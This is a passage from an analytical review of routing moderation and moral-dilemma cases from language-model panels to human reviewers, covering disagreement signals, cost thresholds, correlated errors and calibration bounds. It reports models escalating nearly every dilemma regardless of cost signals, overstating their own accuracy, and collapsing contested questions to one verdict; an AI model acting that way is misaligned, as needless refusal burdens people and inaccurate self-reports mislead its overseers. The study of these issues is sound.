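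Some evidence suggests that values play a part. HateXplain is another hate-speech dataset, whose annotators label posts as hateful, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo found that 42.6% of all disagreement in it was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, which they attribute to different values about where hate begins. Three labels make three pairs, so an even spread would put about 33% of the disagreement on each. The higher figure fits their explanation, but annotators with identical values could produce the same pattern if the definition of "hate" were vague.

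Neither of Wawer and Chudziak's experiments included professional moderators, which also matters because moderators apply a platform's policy. A slur in a friendly joke may divide ordinary raters but still be an easy case under a rule that bans the word outright. Conversely, a post that raters agree is vile can be a hard case for a moderator if no clause in the policy covers it. The corpus also dates from 2022 or earlier, so the models may have been trained on its posts. Results on English-language American posts may not carry over to other languages.

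### Different models with the same instructions

A panel can also consist of different models that all receive the same instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the same texts without discussing them. The entropy of the models' votes, which is higher when the votes are more evenly split, averaged 0.178 on texts where all three researchers agreed and 0.551 on texts where they disagreed.

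This is a clearer separation than either hate-speech experiment found, and it did not require anyone to write conflicting instructions. But most of these texts were probably unclear rather than contested, in the terms used here. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of labelling rules, agreement rose both among the people and between people and models, and a more precise definition would not usually end a dispute over values. The finding is still useful to platforms, which could use splits to choose which texts people read when revising the rules, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest.

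### Moral dilemmas

Results are worse for open moral questions. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from the "Am I the Asshole" forum. They had a model rewrite 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 as plain accounts of dilemmas, without the forum's jargon. To make models less likely to recognise the source and recall the verdict, they kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 for each.

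The researchers asked ten models for as many judgments on each dilemma as people had given. They then measured the gap between the share of human judgments that were "acceptable" and the share of model judgments that were. If 50% of human judgments and 80% of model judgments are "acceptable", the gap is 0.3.

Across all the dilemmas, the average gap between models' and people's judgments was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A council that pooled judgments from all the models had the smallest gap, at 0.22. The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed and grew as opinion divided. On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, it was about 0.3 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. In these cases, models often settled on one verdict, which was usually "acceptable" according to an earlier version of the paper by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025).

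Some increase in the gap is inevitable. A panel that always gave the popular verdict unanimously would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agreed and 0.5 when people were evenly divided. The council's gap of 0.3 therefore means that its members disagreed somewhat, but that may be too little for a router to detect. On an evenly divided dilemma, a gap of 0.3 means that 80% of the council's answers were on one side. Five answers drawn at random from such a council would split at least four to one about 74% of the time, so a router with an 80% threshold would count most of those votes as agreement and leave the dilemma to the models.

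This calculation applies an average gap to every dilemma, though the actual gap will vary. But its result is consistent with the debate experiment by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, in which pairs of models often agreed immediately on dilemmas that had divided people.

The models' justifications suggest that they consider a narrower range of values than people do, and so have less to disagree about. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in human and model justifications into 60 types. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the mentions in model justifications and 35.2% in human ones. Nine of the ten were the same in both lists, so the models drew mostly on the values people mention most and left out much of the rest, such as inclusivity and communication. The difference was greatest on the dilemmas that divided people most, where people brought in a wider variety of values and the models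 did not.

Instructions can bring a model's answers somewhat closer to people's. Russo and colleagues gave the model a sample of the values people tend to mention on the topic, drawing a new sample for each answer. This improved the match with people by 64.3%. Wawer and Chudziak did something similar with five hand-written perspectives, but Russo and colleagues' method is more systematic and has the advantage of basing the mix of values on human justifications instead of a designer's guess. Nobody has yet used panels built this way to route cases.

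### Two verdicts or three

A model on the panel may also recognise that a question divides people but have no way to report it, because the only permitted verdicts are "keep" and "remove". *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including 100 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum on which human annotators had split evenly. When GPT-4o could answer "debatable", it did so for 73% of these dilemmas. Without that option, only 21% of its answers were neutral. On a second set of moral stories, the figures were 84% and 30%.

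How often a model stays neutral also depends on its role. The table below gives the share of the Reddit dilemmas on which each model stayed neutral in three roles: answering the question itself, comparing two short arguments for opposite answers, and judging a debate between two copies of itself. The models could choose a neutral option in all three.

| Model | Answering | Comparing arguments | Judging a debate |
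|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.0% | 26.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 10.7% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5% | 0.7% | 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0% | 26.7% | 25.5% |

With one exception, models that called a dilemma debatable when answering it were much more likely to take a side when comparing arguments about it. The comparison prompt may explain part of the difference, because it told models to judge which answer was more helpful, accurate and detailed. A model can rate one argument as better written and still rate the dilemma as debatable.

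A router could add "debatable" as a third verdict and escalate a case when enough models choose it, but these results do not show that this would work. The benchmark includes only questions that people disagree about, so a model that answered "debatable" every time would score 100%. Mistral 7B came close to that on the Reddit dilemmas, and only a test that included easy questions could show whether it distinguishes contested questions from easy ones or answers "debatable" regardless. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

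Taking a side is also less harmful on a panel than in a single judge. If half the models firmly answer "keep" and half firmly answer "remove", the router can detect the split and send the case to human reviewers. It would miss a contested case if the models all took the same side, and Radharapu and colleagues found some signs that models share tendencies, such as favoring saving the greater number of people.

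### Signals from a single model

A single model's probabilities also contain some information about how people divide. On the hate-speech corpus, Wang and Li compared human votes with the probabilities that three recent models gave to the possible labels. For every model, the full set of probabilities was closer to the distribution of human votes than its top label alone. The improvement was largest for Claude Sonnet 5, whose average distance from the human votes fell from 0.232 to 0.178 (0 is a perfect match). But the link between a model's certainty and agreement among people varied by model and dataset, so a threshold that works for one model can't be assumed to work for another.

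The length of a model's reasoning is another candidate. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025), 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, judged the same pairs. Davidson varied the difficulty by changing the slurs. Choosing between a racist post and a harmless one is easy, but when both posts contain the same slur, the judge has to look for other differences.

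People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning. Since the language didn't distinguish the posts, Gemini 2.5 Pro relied more often on context such as the topic, the replies and the number of likes. In one case it chose a post because 26 people had liked it and only 2 had liked the other.

The time people took correlated only weakly with the length of the models' reasoning on single decisions, at 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Grouping pairs at random produced no such rise, so averaging alone does not explain the improvement. Reasoning length is therefore a poor guide to which individual posts need human review, but it could help a platform decide which kinds of post to send for review.

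Models also chose the same post as the person less often when they reasoned longer. Agreement ranged from 75% to 95% across models on the fifth of pairs where each model reasoned least, and from 51% to 63% on the fifth where it reasoned most, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Neither result shows that long reasoning identifies contested cases. Only one person judged each pair, so the experiment could not measure disagreement among people. Some of the slowest choices were between two posts without slurs. People took about 69% longer over these than over the easiest pairs, and the models wrote about two to eleven times as much. Few people would argue for removing either post. The choice was difficult because there was little reason to pick one over the other. A router that relied on reasoning length could send many such harmless cases to reviewers.

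## Where should the threshold be set, given what false alarms and missed cases cost?

No score described so far cleanly separates the cases that divide people from the rest. Any threshold will therefore produce false alarms, missed cases or both, and the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The calculation is short, but weighing the mistakes against each other is much harder.

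### The cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the simplest version. Suppose a review costs *r*, a wrong verdict costs *e*, and a correct verdict from the models costs nothing. If the models are right with probability *p*, leaving the case to them costs (1 − *p*)*e* on average. Escalating it costs *r*. Escalation is cheaper when *r* < (1 − *p*)*e*, which rearranges to:

*p* < 1 − *r*/*e*

If an error counts as four times the loss of a review, a case should go to a human reviewer when the models are less than 75% likely to be right. Leaving a case to models that are 70% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 reviews, which is more than the one review needed to check it. At 80% the expected loss is 0.8 reviews, so the models' verdict should stand. This is Chow's reject rule with both losses written out, and the threshold depends only on their ratio.

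The rule requires the true value of *p*. If a model overstates its chance of being right by 10 points, a threshold meant to be 75% is really 65%, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the average cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. Hendrickx and colleagues also warn against applying Chow's rule to confidence scores that developers have estimated from data. A panel's majority share is not *p* either, so before using the rule, a platform would have to check how often four-to-one and three-to-two majorities had been right on past cases.

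So far the reviewer has been infallible. If the reviewer is right with probability *h*, escalation costs *r* + (1 − *h*)*e*, and the rule becomes:

*p* < *h* − *r*/*e*

If *h* is 90% and the costs stay the same, the threshold drops from 75% to 65%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this formula for a small model that hands work to a stronger one, but the algebra is the same when a person receives the case.

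An unreliable reviewer can make escalation pointless. When there are only two verdicts and the models choose the likelier one, *p* is at least 50%. At four to one, escalation can be worthwhile only if reviewers are right more than 75% of the time. The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on every case. If the cases that confuse models also confuse people, *h* will be lowest on the cases the router escalates.

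A contested case may have no verdict that everyone would accept as right, so *p* and *h* may have no clear meaning. The rule still works if it uses *q*, the chance that a case is contested, and *m*, the cost of leaving a contested case to the models. The router should escalate a case when *q* is greater than *r*/*m*. If a missed case costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is a 10% chance that the case is contested.

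### A worked example with 10,000 cases

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 cases, of which 500 are contested. A low threshold for escalation catches 90% of the contested cases and also flags 20% of the others. A high threshold catches 60% of the contested cases and flags 5% of the others.

| | No review | Narrow net | Wide net | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested cases caught | 0 | 300 | 450 | 500 |
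| False alarms | 0 | 475 | 1,900 | 9,500 |
| Total reviews | 0 | 775 | 2,350 | 10,000 |
| Share of reviews needed | n/a | 39% | 19% | 5% |
| Missed cases | 500 | 200 | 50 | 0 |

Moving from the narrow net to the wide one adds 1,575 reviews and catches 150 more contested cases, or one for every 10.5 extra reviews. The wide net is therefore better when a missed case counts as more than 10.5 reviews. If a missed case counts as 4 reviews, the total is 775 + 200 × 4 = 1,575 for the narrow net and 2,550 for the wide one. If it counts as 20 reviews, the totals are 4,775 and 3,350, so the wide net is better.

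The 19% in the table makes the wide net look better than it is. The platform is deciding whether to pay for the 1,575 extra reviews, and only 150 of them, or 9.5%, go to contested cases.

By the same calculation, the narrow net is better than no review once a missed case costs more than 2.6 reviews, and reviewing everything is better than the wide net only once a missed case costs more than 153 reviews.

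These figures are based on the assumptions that a review always prevents the harm of a missed case, that a false alarm wastes only the review, and that the platform has enough reviewers to avoid long queues. If reviewers simply approve the panel's majority verdict on half of the contested cases they receive, the break-even point between the two nets doubles to 21 reviews.

Both nets are more selective than the panel router that Wawer and Chudziak tested on 600 posts. The router caught 85% of the posts that strongly divided raters but also flagged about 63% of the rest. At those rates, the platform would need about 6,400 reviews to catch about 420 contested cases, so only about 7% of reviews would be of contested cases. Ordinary posts would probably produce fewer false alarms, because raters had moderately disagreed on a third of the posts in that sample.

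### What the mistakes cost in moral cases

Social media users seem to mind waiting for a moderator much less than they mind errors. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, surveyed 160 people about the decisions of an invented platform on 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Half of the participants could give any number they liked, so that a reaction twice as strong could get a number twice as large. After rescaling the answers to a range from −100 to 100, the researchers put the value of missing a hateful post at −28.1, of flagging a harmless one at −16.7 and of waiting for a moderator at −4.8. (The paper's discussion concludes that users mind wrongful flags more, but its own figures show the opposite.)

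Under the cost rule, these values give a different threshold for each verdict. A "keep" verdict should stand only if it is at least 83% likely to be right, since 1 − 4.8/28.1 is 0.83. For "remove", the threshold is 71%. Using one threshold for both would treat the two errors as equally bad.

Participants also gave correct decisions a positive value, and counting it changes which policy is best. When Lammerts and colleagues counted it, the best policy in five of six tests was to accept every machine decision. When they counted only errors and waiting, the best policy escalated 20% to 32% of posts from the dataset used to train the models, and at least 98% of posts from another dataset. The second method seems fairer, because the first counts the value of the machine's correct decisions but not the value of a correct decision that a moderator might make after the wait.

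The average value for waiting also hides disagreement among participants. Their agreement score for waiting was −0.31, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative score means more disagreement than chance. For missed hate speech, the score was 0.92. The survey also took the user's point of view, so it did not fully count the harm to moderators of reading hateful posts. Under the wide net, more than nine in ten of the extra reviews are false alarms. Some of those posts will be undisputed because they are obviously vile, and a person still has to read them.

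Companies may price the same mistakes differently. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, priced a review at the reviewer's wages and an error at the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so a verdict should go to a reviewer only if its chance of being right is below 36%. Letting a verdict with a 40% chance of being right stand is cheaper than paying someone to check it. However, their published formula counts each error twice, as a loss when the model makes it and as a saving when a reviewer catches it, which raises the threshold to 68%. Neither threshold accounts for harm to users who stay on the platform.

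Delay can itself cause serious harm. American rules require hospitals and organ agencies to offer each donated kidney to patients in order of priority, but kidneys deteriorate during this process, and nearly 30% of those recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. Sending a kidney out of sequence may save it, but it passes over people who were ahead in the queue. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) treat bypassing people unnecessarily as *β* times as bad as risking a usable kidney. A kidney should then stay in sequence only if its chance of early acceptance is at least 1/(1 + *β*).

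They chose a *β* of 0.5, which puts that line at 67%. A *β* of 1 would put it at 50%. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would therefore leave the sequence if *β* were 0.5 but stay in it if *β* were 1.

Pollack and colleagues also avoid having to put a number on the burden of a review. Each of two simple models recommends an action only if its whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of the line between the two actions. The system escalates a kidney if the models recommend opposite actions or if neither recommends one, which happened for 6.5% of 21,574 test kidneys. This reserves review for cases where the uncertainty could change the decision. However, a more complex model stood in for the human reviewers, so the study did not measure how long people would take or how much the kidneys would deteriorate during the wait.

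Leaving a case to models may also be wrong when their verdict is correct. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that handing some grave decisions to AI wrongs the people concerned even if human experts would have reached the same verdict. Someone sentenced to life in prison, for instance, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what the sentence means for them.

If this loss has a cost *d*, the threshold becomes 1 − (*r* − *d*)/*e*, where *r* is the cost of a review and *e* is the cost of an error. If an error still costs four times as much as a review, and *d* is half the cost of a review, the threshold rises from 75% to 87.5%. Once *d* is as large as the cost of a review, every such case should go to a person, however accurate the models are.

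Weighing the loss against the expense of human review may understate Susienka's argument, which defends a right to a human decision. People should not lose a right because reviewers become expensive. But the argument is about duties that judges, doctors and citizens owe to particular people, so it applies less clearly to a decision about a rude comment, though perhaps more to a permanent ban that cuts off someone's income.

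### Who should set the ratio

Someone has to decide how many needless reviews to accept to avoid one missed case, because the data cannot determine this number. In medicine, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends basing thresholds on medical rather than statistical arguments. For example, treating everyone with at least a 5% risk means accepting up to 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) similarly describes a cost ratio as the number of one kind of error that someone would trade for one of the other. Choosing the wide net over the narrow one means accepting 9.5 more false alarms for each additional contested case caught.

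A team that sets a threshold weighs false alarms against missed cases, even if it never discusses the ratio. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) notes that common software weights both kinds of error equally by default, and that keeping the default is also a judgment about which error is worse. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) says more generally that a decision threshold reflects how the decision-maker values each possible outcome.

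Philosophers of science have a related dispute about how much evidence a claim needs. The argument from inductive risk, which *Inductive Risk* traces to Richard Rudner in 1953, holds that scientists should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, reply that the threshold is still open to the charge of being arbitrary when scientists appeal to social values. Even if they are right about scientific claims, a platform has to weigh consequences because it is choosing an action. But part of their objection also applies to platforms, since no commitment to free expression can establish that an error is as bad as four reviews rather than five.

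A platform rarely needs that much precision. In the example, anyone who considers one missed case as bad as 10.5 to 153 reviews should choose the wide net. People who disagree about the exact number may therefore still agree on a policy. They need to decide whether catching one more post that divides people is worth reading 10 or 11 more posts.

The developer of a model is badly placed to set the threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proposes telling models in the prompt how confident they must be before answering, concedes that the ideal penalty for an error depends on the problem, the application and the users. The platform's engineers know the application, but other people bear most of the consequences of false alarms and missed cases. Its finance department would probably count lost customers, as Bachar and colleagues did.

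The people responsible for the platform's policy should set the ratio and publish it, after hearing from the users whose posts come down, the people those posts target and the moderators. Susienka goes further and wants the public to determine, through deliberation, which decisions must stay with people. Little of this consultation has happened, even in research. Pollack and colleagues leave finding the right *β* to future work and suggest learning from clinicians and organ procurement staff, but they do not mention the patients who would lose their place in the queue.

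### The thresholds that models already have

If a platform lets a model decide when to escalate, the model's tendency to escalate determines the balance between false alarms and missed cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this tendency in eight models on four ordinary tasks: predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

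The researchers told each model how reliable a simple rule was for the kind of case it was judging, to separate the model's caution from its beliefs about its own accuracy. For example, they said that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The last column below uses the cost rule to convert each threshold into the error cost that would justify it.

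| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No price is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No price is high enough |

A threshold can exceed 100% because the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates, and for the last two models that line was still above 50% at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. A platform that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would cut the implied weight given to an error by four-fifths, probably without noticing.

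The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were also often wrong. The researchers removed the signal and worked out what accuracy would explain each model's escalation rate. This self-estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but the estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

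Telling a model how much worse an error was than escalating helped most when the model also reasoned before deciding. The researchers told two models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often each made the choice that the 75% threshold required.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
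| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of a review. The model then made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every task, including film preferences, which it had not trained on. Without the signal, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a ratio of four to one it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. So the model had learned the arithmetic but could not estimate the probability it needed, and for a contested post, the probability that the panel is right is not given.

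Other research found that telling a model the costs is not enough. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question as the stated penalty for errors rose, even when it was high enough that they should usually have abstained. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that models did not respond to penalties stated in prompts, and got better results by building the penalty into training. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than one model meant to adjust to any penalty, so a platform that changed its cost ratio might have to retrain.

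Applying the threshold outside the model is safer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, did this with a recalibrated estimate of whether each answer was right, which guarantees that raising the threshold never makes the system answer more questions. But when Moon calibrated the estimate on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse at a 75% threshold than telling the model that it could abstain. A platform would therefore need to calibrate the estimate on its own cases.

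### Is it sensible to escalate almost every dilemma?

Models escalated 68% to 98% of the Moral Machine dilemmas with a signal and 71% to 100% without one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider these high rates appropriate.

The cost rule partly supports them. With the signal, the models correctly predicted the survey respondent's choice 61% to 70% of the time, below the 75% line. Even for the most accurate model, escalating a typical dilemma is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a review.

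But some dilemmas are easier to predict than the typical one. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) varied nine factors, including whether the car would spare people or pets, more lives or fewer, and pedestrians crossing legally or illegally. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, many lives over few, and the young over the old. A model should be able to predict most people's choice between a child and a dog. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give only overall rates, so readers can't tell whether the models escalated such dilemmas less often than ones that divide people.

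There is reason to suspect that they did not. The signal, which described how predictable the choice was, made little difference to most models' escalation rates. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which escalated 98% and 97% of the dilemmas with a signal, were also the two with thresholds over 100% on ordinary tasks, so they may be just as cautious on those tasks as on the dilemmas. Qwen3.5-9B is more encouraging, because something about the dilemmas made it more cautious than usual. Its threshold of 56% implies that it should act on most dilemmas when it is 61% accurate, yet it escalated 68% of them.

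Explicitly offering the option to abstain can also raise the abstention rate by itself. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, although it should have risen. A high rate of abstention or escalation is therefore weak evidence that a model's decisions reflect the costs.

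Models can also be far too decisive about moral questions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked people and models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney or to flip a coin. People often chose the coin, but models rarely did, even when it was replaced with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". On scenarios designed to divide people, most models often favoured the patient that the majority of people had not chosen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for the Moral Machine, where models' preferences were almost deterministic and people's were more graded.

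The difference may come from what the models were asked to do. The kidney study asked them to make a moral choice, while DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked them to predict someone else's. A model can consistently make the same choice and still predict a stranger's choice with little confidence, so a panel asked only for verdicts could agree on a dilemma that the same models would escalate.

A wrong prediction is not necessarily a moral error either, because the model might have misjudged the survey rather than the ethics. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the survey's apparent support for valuing some lives above others came from its trolley-style dilemmas, and they report different results with a revised design.

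Sending nearly every case to a human reviewer can be reasonable when cases are rare and lives depend on them. On a platform like the example, it would make sense only if missing one case were worse than carrying out 153 reviews. Researchers could use the Moral Machine data to test whether the models' tendency to escalate is useful for routing. They could group the dilemmas by how evenly respondents divided, then check whether models escalate the close ones more often than the lopsided ones.

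## How can mistakes be found among the cases left to the models?

A router that sends cases to human reviewers only when the models disagree cannot detect a mistake that all the models make. If all five models on the panel mistake a joke for a threat, the vote is five to zero, as it would be for a real threat. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because even a router that requires unanimity accepts a unanimous verdict.

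The models can make mistakes on the cases left to them by returning a verdict that nearly everyone would reject, or by settling a contested case as if nobody disputed it. The second mistake is harder to find afterwards, because the verdict may well match what most people think.

A verdict can also be controversial when the copies agree on it for similar reasons. In Wawer and Chudziak's four-category study, human disagreement averaged 0.59 on the 41 posts with such agreement, not far below the 0.66 average for all 1,000 posts. Their router would leave all 41 to the models, though one that required unanimity would send any with four-to-one votes to human reviewers.

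### How often do models make the same mistake?

The best recent measurement comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested three of the strongest models of 2026, each from a different company. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses, and their choices were compared with reference labels. On 400 general pairs, the models were wrong about 8% of the time. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times as often as if their errors were unrelated. On 300 pairs about safety, the figure was 72%, or 2.5 times as often. Models that were both wrong also agreed with each other, because there were only two responses to choose from.

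Hossain and colleagues convert this overlap into an effective number of models. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, the formula is:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For the three models, *ρ* was 0.56 on the general pairs, so the effective number is 3/2.12, or 1.4. Part of the overlap arises because the same pairs are hard for every strong model, but some overlap remained after adjusting for this. On the safety pairs, some of the shared errors may be differences of opinion, because capable models can have good reasons to reject a reference label.

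Using strong models from several companies does not solve the problem, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.42 on the general pairs, about the same as for three models from Google (0.40). Mixing strong models with small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, worked better because the error correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so a typical one would disagree on at least a quarter of the pairs with a model that is right 92% of the time, usually because the small model was wrong. Using its disagreements to detect shared errors would therefore produce many false alarms.

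Unanimity is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had 100 human labels, and the most common label counted as correct. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The spread of the models' votes correlated only weakly (0.30) with the spread of the human labels.

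Better models may make this problem worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but a router that looks for disagreement may miss a larger share of them.

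Even a single dissenting model can be useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. So at least one dissenting model was right on about nine in ten of the 15.7% of questions that the majority got wrong. A router that escalated every question with any dissent would catch these mistakes, but would also escalate many questions that the majority had answered correctly.

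All of this evidence comes from tasks with reference answers. The closest equivalent for moral judgments is *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), which gave 500 short moral cases to people and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% to 89% of the cases, and matched each other on 91%. Each case had only two possible labels, so these figures imply that a typical pair of models both departed from the human majority on about 7% of cases. A second model therefore shared about 60% of the first model's departures, compared with the 11% expected if their departures were unrelated.

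When the models agree with each other but depart from the majority view of three people, they are not necessarily making a moral mistake, but a router would not flag the case for anyone to check. Comparing the models' reasons would not help much, because those reasons may be similar even when people would have raised different ones. On everyday moral questions, the principles cited by two of these models had an average overlap of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for two people and 0.35 for a person and a model.

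### Setting a limit on wrong verdicts

Comparing models with each other cannot expose an error they share, so a platform needs human labels for at least some cases. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use such labels to limit the share of wrong verdicts among those that stand without review. They tested the method on choosing the better of two texts, but it works the same way for "keep" and "remove":

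1. The developer asks the model for a verdict five times, each time showing it examples of how a different human annotator judged earlier cases. These simulated annotators each give a probability, and the average becomes the model's confidence. If they put the probability of "remove" at 90%, 80%, 90%, 40% and 70%, the verdict is "remove" with 74% confidence.
2. The developer collects a calibration set, meaning cases that people have already labelled. Jung and colleagues used 500 in their main tests. Where a case has several labels, the majority counts as the right answer.
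3. Starting with a strict confidence threshold, the developer counts how many calibration cases clear it and how many of the model's verdicts on them are wrong. An exact binomial bound then gives the highest true error rate that is still plausible. At 90% confidence, this is the highest rate at which so few errors would have at least a 10% chance of occurring.
4. The developer lowers the threshold a little and repeats the calculation, stopping when the bound rises above the chosen error limit. The last threshold that passed becomes the one in use.

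Suppose the error limit is 10% and the model makes no mistakes on the calibration cases that clear the threshold. If its true error rate were 10%, the chance of a perfect record on *n* cases would be 0.9ⁿ. That is 10.9% for 21 cases and 9.8% for 22, so the developer needs at least 22 error-free cases to bring the chance below 10%. The minimum rises to 38 cases with one error and 52 with two. The search therefore has to begin at a threshold that at least 22 calibration cases clear.

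The published results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from older models (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo). The system tried the cheapest model first and passed a case to a stronger one when confidence was too low. On a set of text summaries, its target was to agree with the human majority at least 90% of the time. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, each with a different random calibration set, and gave a judgment on 55.7% of the cases on average.

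The bound is worth using because two simpler methods met the target in less than half of runs. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in 42.0% of runs. Choosing a threshold for GPT-4-turbo from the error rate observed on the calibration set, without the bound, met it in 47.5%. A threshold that looks just good enough on past cases will often be too lenient on new ones. Stronger models should cover more cases, but a threshold chosen for them without the bound would have the same problem.

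### Cheaper guarantees, and a flaw

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) changes both the confidence score and the calibration. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so SCOPE presents the two options in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a model gives an option 95% when it comes first and 25% when it comes second, the average is 60%, which is too low to pass a strict threshold. This takes two runs of the model instead of five, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

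The calibration step keeps a running total. With a 10% error limit, each correct verdict that clears the threshold adds 0.1 and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. A threshold passes if the total is at least 1, so ten correct verdicts with no wrong ones are enough.

| Wrong verdicts in the calibration set | Cases needed with the binomial bound | Cases needed with the running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 10 |
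| 1 | 38 | 20 |
| 2 | 52 | 30 |

The running total needs fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. The binomial method is designed so that at least 90% of calibration sets produce a threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit. SCOPE's guarantee covers only the average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so it doesn't protect a platform that draws a bad one. In tests with a 10% limit, Badshah and colleagues found average error rates of about 9.7% to 9.9%, with coverage from 25% to 98% depending on the model and dataset. With averages so close to the limit, many individual runs probably exceeded it.

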